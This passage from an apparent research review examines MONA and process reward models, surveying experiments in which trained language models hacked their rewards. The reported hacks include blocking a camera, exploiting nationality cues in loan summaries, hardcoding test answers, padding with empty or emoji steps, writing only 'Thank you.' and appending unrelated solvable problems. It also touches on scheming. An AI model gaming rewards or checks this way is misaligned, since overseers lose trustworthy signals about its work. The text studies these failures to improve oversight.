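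Myopic training prevents the agent from coordinating with its own later decisions, but not from exploiting the frozen model's. The researchers support this distinction with an additional test, in which they took summaries from different stages of ordinary training and had a frozen model make the decisions. Early in training, the agent's strategy worked almost regardless of which model made the decision. Later, the agent found a better strategy that relied more on its own decisions. The early strategy is close to a single-step hack, and the researchers compare it to the one that appeared when the frozen model supplied the approval. Rollout scores can therefore turn a two-step hack into a single-step one, which myopic training does not prevent.

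Scores based on another policy do not always bring the hack back. It depends on whether the model that finishes the work would also finish the hack. In the grid world with the camera, the well-behaved policy behind the scores would not have taken advantage of a blocked camera, so helping it did not require blocking one. The frozen loan model, by contrast, did respond to the information about nationality. In the earlier example, where a policy copies the answer 14 from a file, almost any competent model would finish the hack, because it only has to repeat the number.

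### Six sources of approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer sets the approval | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves steps that would help | The agent is limited to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | A step can look useful when it is not |
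| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecaster may expect a hack to succeed and not mention it |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
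| Has the agent finish the task in the real environment, and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | The agent has all the incentives of ordinary training |

They expect that predicting a step's usefulness will often be the best choice, because judging a plan is easier than devising one. The main coding and loan experiments used approval based on such predictions.

The prediction market shows that giving a score in advance is not enough. In the loan task, traders might notice signs of nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing the reason for their prediction. Although the traders score the summary before seeing its consequences, they are predicting the judge's verdict rather than whether the designer would accept the method.

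An outcome-distilled PRM can fall into several rows of the table, depending on how the developer produces its scores. If a fixed model finishes the work from each new step, that model corresponds to the overseer who finishes the task, as in the loan experiment. If the current policy finishes the work, as in *VinePPO*, the method belongs with simulated outcomes. For a written solution to a mathematics problem, the simulator is perfect, because the task involves nothing beyond writing the text. The incentives are then essentially those of ordinary training.

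A PRM that a developer trains once and then leaves fixed is closer to the prediction market. It scores a new step without running anything, so the score does not depend on what happens after that step. But it learned from the consequences of earlier steps, and it was trained to predict the judge's verdict. It might give a new hack a low score because its training data contained nothing similar. That low score protects against the hack, but it is only a prediction error. If the developer retrains the PRM on the policy's latest attempts, it will learn that the hack succeeds, and the protection will disappear.

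Process advantage verifiers, which are partly myopic, also get their scores from final answers. They therefore lack the independent approval that MONA needs.

### A learned overseer

Designers can provide perfect approval in a small grid world because they can calculate how a well-behaved policy would perform. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a learned model supplies the approval instead.

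| Training in the camera grid world | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval from a known good policy | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published contrast but do not come from an independent rerun. For the last row, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of states and actions. One predicted the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of reward hacking, and the approval was the difference between these probabilities.

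The absence of hacking in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The agent had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and no learned-overseer run had more than 3,072. Most settings were run only once. Heath points out that an agent failing at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. With so little training, an ordinary agent might not have learned to block the camera either.

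The learned overseer was also trained on labels identifying which behaviour was hacking, information that an outcome-distilled PRM would lack. In the original task, pushing in two boxes earned more reward than pushing in one, so a model trained only on that reward would learn to score the hack highly. Even if longer training showed that Heath's overseer works well, the result would support learning from labels of bad behaviour, not from final rewards.

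### Hacks that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers without solving the problem. The penalty for long programs reduced the reward for this strategy, but MONA itself did not discourage it.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less dangerous. One action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer, and the designer can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. A plan with many steps can lead to situations that no human has seen, where the overseer's judgment is less reliable.

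This reply is reasonable if the overseer can understand each step, but the right step size may be hard to choose for a very capable agent. Even a short message can have a large effect if it persuades someone to do something harmful. Asking the agent to explain each step might help an overseer judge it, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes single-step hacking more likely, because the agent can use the explanation to persuade the overseer.

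To reduce flattery, Liang and colleagues propose showing overseers simulated results of an AI system's advice. A person who sees that the advice led to a bad purchase will be less impressed by how pleasant it sounded. But using the results also rewards an agent for arranging results that look good. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but would keep approval independent of outcomes and use other methods to make the overseer harder to mislead.

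### Steps that an overseer cannot judge

An overseer can reward only plans they can recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer approving moves in advance would probably have rejected it. MONA excludes strategies that people cannot understand, including very good ones.

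Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that this kind of training removes the narrow incentive it targets but expects it to make advanced systems much less useful. In one of his examples, an AI agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature was used to treat the supplier's steel bolts. This might be the right question, but to reward it correctly, the overseer would have to distinguish it from thousands of similar questions that would not help. That might require nearly as much knowledge of the design as the agent has. The agent's only reason to prefer the useful question is that the overseer will score it higher.

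The policy-improvement theorem implies that if the approval is an expert's exact value function, the agent does at least as well as the expert by the task's own reward, so MONA does not limit it to copying the expert. The theorem does not provide a way to obtain that value function for a long engineering project. One proposal, from the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, is to have AI systems debate each step in front of a human, so that the human can judge steps too difficult to assess alone.

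The designer can also give up some of the safety by letting training count rewards for a few steps ahead. In the camera grid world, looking further ahead generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to hack. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a range of look-ahead lengths that gave good performance without hacking, but they could measure hacking directly, and a designer who cannot would have to guess how far ahead to let training look.

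MONA's advantage in the coding experiment shows that a lower measured reward need not mean worse work. The experiment does not settle Byrnes's objection, because the task had only two steps and a small language model could judge the tests from a page of text. One reader of the blog post asked for trials on tasks that the researchers had not chosen for their reward-hacking potential. The team agreed that these would be useful but said they had moved on to other projects. In 2025 the team advised developers to monitor current systems more closely and keep MONA for cases where they could trust neither their monitors nor their outcome judge.

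### Short-sighted training and far-sighted agents

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued against myopic training in 2020, partly because it need not produce an agent that considers only the present. If an overseer approves steps that will have good long-term results, an agent can score well by predicting those results, and may come to pursue them as goals. Carlsmith makes a related argument in a report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be well behaved during training in order to gain power. He argues that training on short tasks can still make long-term goals more likely if the designer uses those tasks to encourage long-term planning.

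An agent trained with MONA might still choose a single step that commits it to a harmful plan, even though training never rewarded it for the plan's later parts. Farquhar and colleagues credit Ngo with raising this concern and accept that MONA offers no guarantee against it. Their experiments show a change in what training rewards. In the grid world, they started with a small neural network that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained this behaviour away. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering a hack, but results from such a simple network cannot show what goals a more capable agent would develop.

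Ngo also argues that an overseer good enough to train a competitive agent will have to predict the consequences of the agent's actions in detail, and that the prediction could mislead the overseer. Suppose an agent plans to fill a novel with propaganda and writes it one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, finds the propaganda persuasive and gives the paragraph a higher score. An overseer who could not imagine the book in such detail might also fail to recognise a good opening.

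Shah replied that small mistakes in approval are much less likely to encourage a disaster than small mistakes in a reward for long-term results. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person approving each action would have rejected the circling. Ngo answered that a person watching that closely could also have corrected the reward. They broadly agreed that they differed mainly on whether an overseer can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah expected that an overseer more intelligent than the agent could do so.

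Another part of Ngo's case is mathematical. For any approval function M, ordinary training has the same best policies if it uses the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the next possible steps a′. With γ = 1, suppose a person gives 0.1 to opening a file that contains the answer and 0.9 to the best step after it. The reward for opening the file is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the person's objection still counts in ordinary training. Shah questioned why anyone would make this conversion, since the approval has already told the agent which steps are good and ordinary training would have to work it out again.

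The same conversion gives a very different result if M comes from final verdicts. Suppose M for each step is exactly the verdict the work would get if the best policy finished it from there. For a written solution, M stays the same from each step to the best next step, so every reward before the end is zero. The last reward is the judge's verdict on the finished work, which the developer already had before training a step-scoring model.

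## What happens when a model is trained against learned step scores

During training, a policy learns to repeat whatever its process reward model (PRM) scores highly, and it produces text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. A PRM that works well on a fixed set of solutions can therefore fail as a reward. Several teams have trained policies against PRMs since 2024, mostly on mathematics problems. Their PRMs learned from rollouts, human graders or AI judges, so not every failure is evidence about scores learned from final outcomes.

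### Step scores alongside an answer key

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether reward models help when an answer key already checks every solution. They used PPO to train a policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Their PRM was outcome-distilled. A 7-billion-parameter model ran eight rollouts from each step, and the step counted as correct if any rollout reached the right answer. They also trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on the answer key's verdicts. The table gives the policy's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

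| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Answer key | 30.6% |
| Answer key and ORM | 30.6% |
| Answer key and raw PRM scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| Answer key and normalised PRM scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| Answer key and PRM scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Answer key and PRM scores with Delta | 30.7% |
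| Answer key and PRM scores with both | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model (ORM) made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that a prediction of whether the answer is correct adds nothing when the actual result is available.

When raw PRM scores were used as rewards, the policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. One response, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, received about 146 points, while a right answer was worth only 5. The PRM gave the useless steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20 in the published sample, but these were still positive, so 42 steps at 0.12 would be worth as much as a right answer. This is the repeated-step problem, which arises whenever a developer uses raw scores as rewards.

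Some common remedies did not reliably stop padding from raising the reward. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence. With a length penalty, solutions padded with nonsense steps or copies of a middle step still received a higher reward than the original. Dividing the reward by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was copied enough times.

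### How Clip and Delta work

Gao and colleagues proposed two other remedies. In their formulas, q is the question, p⁽ᵏ⁾ is the solution up to the end of step k, and r_process is the PRM's score. The first remedy, Clip, sets the reward for step k to

r(q, p⁽ᵏ⁾) = min(r_process(q, p⁽ᵏ⁾) − η, 0)

where η is a threshold that the developer chooses. Steps that score above the threshold earn nothing, and steps below it lose points. With an invented threshold of 0.8, a step scored 0.98 earns 0 and a step scored 0.12 loses 0.68. Padding can therefore never raise the total.

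The second remedy, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with K steps,

r(q, p⁽ᵏ⁾) = r_process(q, p⁽ᵏ⁾) − r_process(q, p⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾) if k < K − 1

r(q, p⁽ᵏ⁾) = r_process(q, p⁽ᵏ⁾) if k = K − 1

r(q, p⁽ᵏ⁾) = 0 if k = K

The last step gets no step reward because the answer key already judges it. The return for a step is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Writing rₖ for the PRM's score at step k, the step rewards from step k onwards add up to

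(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + rₖ₋₁ₗₐₛₜ = rₖ

where the final term is the score of the second-to-last step.

The total return for any step before the last is therefore α · rₖ plus the verdict, where α is the weight on step scores. The return for the last step is the verdict alone. The four-step solution below uses invented scores, with the verdict left out and α set to 1.

| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Return from this step on |
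|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | not used | 0 | 0 |

Each step's return contains its own score and none of the later ones, so a policy gains nothing by adding more steps.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but its scores change the average update, while shaping's do not. Shaping rewards each step with the new score minus the previous one, so each step's return is the verdict minus a baseline. Delta's return instead includes rₖ, which depends on the step the policy has just chosen. Subtracting the previous score, rₖ₋₁, would not change the average update, because the policy can no longer affect that score. On average, Delta therefore credits each step with the verdict plus the change in score that the step caused.

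This is the same kind of credit as in Setlur and colleagues' effective reward. The prover here is a 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts, which is very strong compared with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Gao and colleagues also gave the verdict five times the weight of the step scores, whereas Setlur and colleagues got their best results with three to five times as much weight on the prover. The strong prover and the low weight on step scores may both have limited what the PRM could contribute.

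Its contribution was indeed small. Gao and colleagues compared training on the answer key alone with training that added Clip and Delta, using six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When they took each model's most probable continuation, the change in accuracy on MATH ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9. When they sampled answers at random, all six models improved, by 1.2 points on average. The team did not check whether the reasoning improved.

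### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a step is correct because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. They wrote that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra computation and complicates training. They still considered PRMs useful for choosing among finished responses and for guiding a search.

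For mathematics, code and logic, the team didn't use learned rewards of either kind. It used answer checks, test suites and a reward for correct formatting. With these rules alone, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This showed that a strong model could learn a lot without step rewards.

The account is limited evidence about PRMs. The researchers give no measurements for their PRM, do not state where its labels came from, and caution that their failures do not rule the method out. They had similar trouble with learned rewards that did not score individual steps. In a later stage of training, they used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

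### Human labels and the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model trained on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. It was good at finding errors, with an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model using the sum of the reward model's step scores as the reward, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. Adding an answer-key reward for some problems did not prevent the collapse.

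A response from training illustrates the cause. Its first three steps described how to approach the problem, and the next six were a flawed attempt to solve it. The PRM reasonably scored the opening steps above the faulty ones. With summed rewards, training then made the opening steps more likely and the solution attempt less likely, so the policy learned to discuss problems without solving them.

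Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, in a method they call PURE. If step w has the lowest score in a response of n steps, the return for step t is

min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they cannot change the lowest score. The scores below are invented.

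| Step | PRM score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a plan | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Sets up the equation | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Makes a mistake | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Continues from the mistake | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A second planning step scored 0.9 would raise the summed total from 1.6 to 2.5 but leave the minimum at −0.5. To implement the rule, the team multiplied each score by a weight and then summed as usual. The weight for step i is

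exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With T = 0.1, the value they used, the mistake in this example gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

Using the minimum step score suits scores that measure correctness. If a person has marked a step as wrong, a later correction or a right answer does not remove the penalty, so the rule can penalize an error that the answer key would miss. It would suit rollout scores less well, because a solution would keep the penalty for a difficult passage even after getting through it.

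PURE worked much better than summation. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the best saved version from each training run.

| Training reward | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Answer key for every problem | 48.3% |
| Step scores only, using the minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus the answer key for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Runs with step scores also reached the accuracy of answer-key training in about 30% as many steps. The mixed reward's five-point lead is less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 points of it come from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed reward led by only 0.6 points on average. However, two other starting models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points from the mixed reward, and neither gain depended so heavily on AMC23.

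With step scores alone, reward hacking still began at about training step 270. The policy's step rewards rose while its accuracy fell sharply, and the team saw this in every run without an answer key. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without information about what follows, so it could not penalise a response for containing only a polite remark. An answer key rejects such responses immediately, which is why checking answers to even 10% of the problems helped.

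Another hack came from how the team calculated the baseline. An early version subtracted an average reward for each step, which penalised responses with more steps. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, so the PRM could no longer check the reasoning in parts.

In a run that doubled the weight on step scores, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check at step 361, and training collapsed four steps later. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses a reward of zero, but the policy produced forms of repetition that their detector missed. Human labels had enabled the PRM to correct other errors in the answer key, but it missed these responses too, which the team attributes to the absence of such text from its training data.

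### Rewarding step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2024 AIME problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. They did this with two different PRMs.

Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the probability of success after each step, and Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step as the reward. During training, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. Accurate estimates of the chance of success would have averaged about 0.04 at most, so nearly all of the reward was prediction error that the policy had learned to produce. The run shows how a success-probability score can fail, but Tiwari and colleagues do not report how Skywork's developers obtained their labels, so it does not establish that the PRM learned its step scores from final outcomes.

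To find out what the policy had learned, the team had another language model rephrase the policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style. The other 57% includes anything that survived rephrasing, such as elaborate but wrong arguments, so it is not necessarily better reasoning. Pan and colleagues point out that even a small change to a text produces a prefix that the reward model has probably never seen, which helps explain the sensitivity to wording.

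The other PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to find the first error in a solution. Its developers trained it on labels where rollouts and an AI judge agreed, so it is not outcome-distilled. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. Every response had become the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the score was defensible as a judgment of correctness, but the absence of errors should not have been the whole goal. An accurate estimate of the chance of success would have been zero, because the response ends without an answer.

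Tiwari and colleagues also found that an automated search could construct strings of tokens that raised some PRMs' scores for flawed solutions.

The policy solved almost none of its training problems, so the PRM had very little good work to reinforce, and the policy would also have learned slowly from an answer key. If the policy ever found a correct solution, even a small outcome reward would have made it score higher than the stock sentence. The experiments are good evidence against replacing the outcome judge with a PRM, but they did not test using both together.

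### Gaming the number of steps

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on an AI judge's labels. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, checked each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and a majority vote decided whether each step was labeled correct. The resulting PRM writes a judgment of each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. The best version also explains each judgment.

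The main experiment used only this final verdict as the reward, a single number for each response, produced by a model that had examined the steps. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with an answer key. However, the policy also benefited indirectly from the larger models that had judged the solutions and learned from the labels.

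Including the step judgments in the reward created new problems. One version used

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

Suppose a solution has five steps and one is wrong, so the share of correct steps is 0.8. If the policy splits the correct steps into smaller ones, for a total of 20 steps, the share becomes 0.95 and the reward rises by 0.06, though the mathematics is the same. Rahman and colleagues observed this splitting in training. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps early in the run and in 39 steps later, after it began breaking simple additions into several parts.

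A different formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, had the opposite effect. The policy put its whole solution into one step, which earned the full reward if the PRM gave that step a high score.

The team also tried a rule that gives a step nonzero credit only if the PRM's judgment agrees with the overall result. Steps the PRM judges correct get positive credit in a successful solution, steps it judges incorrect get negative credit in a failed one, and all other steps get zero. This rule produced the highest accuracy, averaging 44.0% on three of the benchmarks against 41.1% for the final verdict alone, and it avoids rewarding a faulty step just because the solution succeeded. Without a penalty for extra steps, however, the policy wrote such long solutions that the PRM missed most of the errors.

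The policy also found a hack when the team used only the final verdict, without step rewards, and did not restrict the format. It learned to attempt the set problem, then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model scored the appended problem and gave a full score, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. This happened with the PRMs and with an ORM that gave only a verdict, though the ORM took about 400 training steps to fail. The team fixed it by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

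### Faults of distillation and faults of learned rewards

Most of these hacks would be possible with any source of labels. Repetition increased the reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment because the developers rewarded raw positive scores, and summing scores from human labels also led to collapse. Splitting solutions into more steps exploited a formula applied to an AI judge's labels. These failures are good reasons to be careful about how a PRM's scores are used in the reward, but they are weak evidence about whether scores learned from outcomes add oversight.

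Learned rewards can also fail without any step scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies learned from an AI judge's assessments of medical and scientific answers. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while scores from a panel of reference judges improved much less. In the medical runs, the weak judge's rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points with policies of three different sizes. On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, performance with the weak judge peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, it continued to improve.

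Distillation's labels measure the wrong thing for oversight. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that rollout labels agreed poorly with human step labels, regardless of the number of rollouts or the capability of the model that ran them.

Rahman and colleagues found a related problem when they showed their AI judge the correct answer. A PRM trained on the resulting labels was slightly worse at finding errors, with an average F1 of 66.4 on ProcessBench compared with 67.5 for the majority vote without the answer. Their explanation is that knowing the answer led the judge to rely partly on the outcome, even though it read every step, so it accepted faulty steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in solutions that did not.

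Retraining the PRM can reduce the faults that arise when the policy moves away from the PRM's training data. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes PRIME, which derives an implicit PRM from outcome labels and keeps updating it on the policy's own attempts. The available comparisons suggest that these step rewards make little difference to accuracy. Cheng and colleagues list an average of 48.9% for a PRIME model and 48.3% for their own answer-key training, while Rahman and colleagues list 43.6% and 43.9% on a different set of benchmarks. The PRIME models had different training recipes, which could hide small effects in either direction. Updating the PRM also cannot correct the outcome judge's errors, since every new label comes from the same judge.

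Faults of that kind would be hard to see in any of the mathematics experiments, because the researchers measured success by final answers. If training with step rewards had led a policy to reach more right answers through worse reasoning, that would have counted as an improvement.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would start with an outcome judge that has a known flaw. Researchers would train some policies on the judge's verdicts alone and others on the same verdicts plus a PRM distilled from them. They could compare how often each group exploits the flaw when both earn the same reward from the judge. A third group, trained with step labels from someone who can recognise the flaw, would show how much added oversight was possible. A literature search found no such comparison, though one may exist.

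Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment comes close to training a model against learned step scores. Rollouts from a frozen model brought the reward hacking back, but the task had only two steps, and the researchers used the rollouts directly without training a process reward model (PRM) on them.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) starts with an exact process reward and systematically degrades it, so that any damage can be traced to a particular property of the verifier. This can show which mistakes in a process check are most dangerous. It would take a further experiment to show whether scores distilled from a flawed outcome judge correct that judge's errors or reproduce them.

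A task in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) would suit that experiment. Each prompt gives a language model six digits to convert and a table that turns the digits 1 and 2 into pairs of digits. A correct answer has twelve digits, but the flawed verifier checks only the last two. A response with only the last pair right earns the same reward as a fully correct one, and the researchers can measure the difference exactly.

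If a policy writes a wrong second pair and the mistake does not affect its chance of getting the last pair right, rollouts will give that step the same label as a correct one, and a PRM trained on those labels will not learn to penalise it. But a policy that has misread the table may make the same mistake again at the end. Its rollouts would then fail more often, and the PRM could learn to penalise early errors that the verifier never checks. Training on this verifier rewards only the last pair, so the penalty would weaken as the policy learned to get that pair right regardless of the others.
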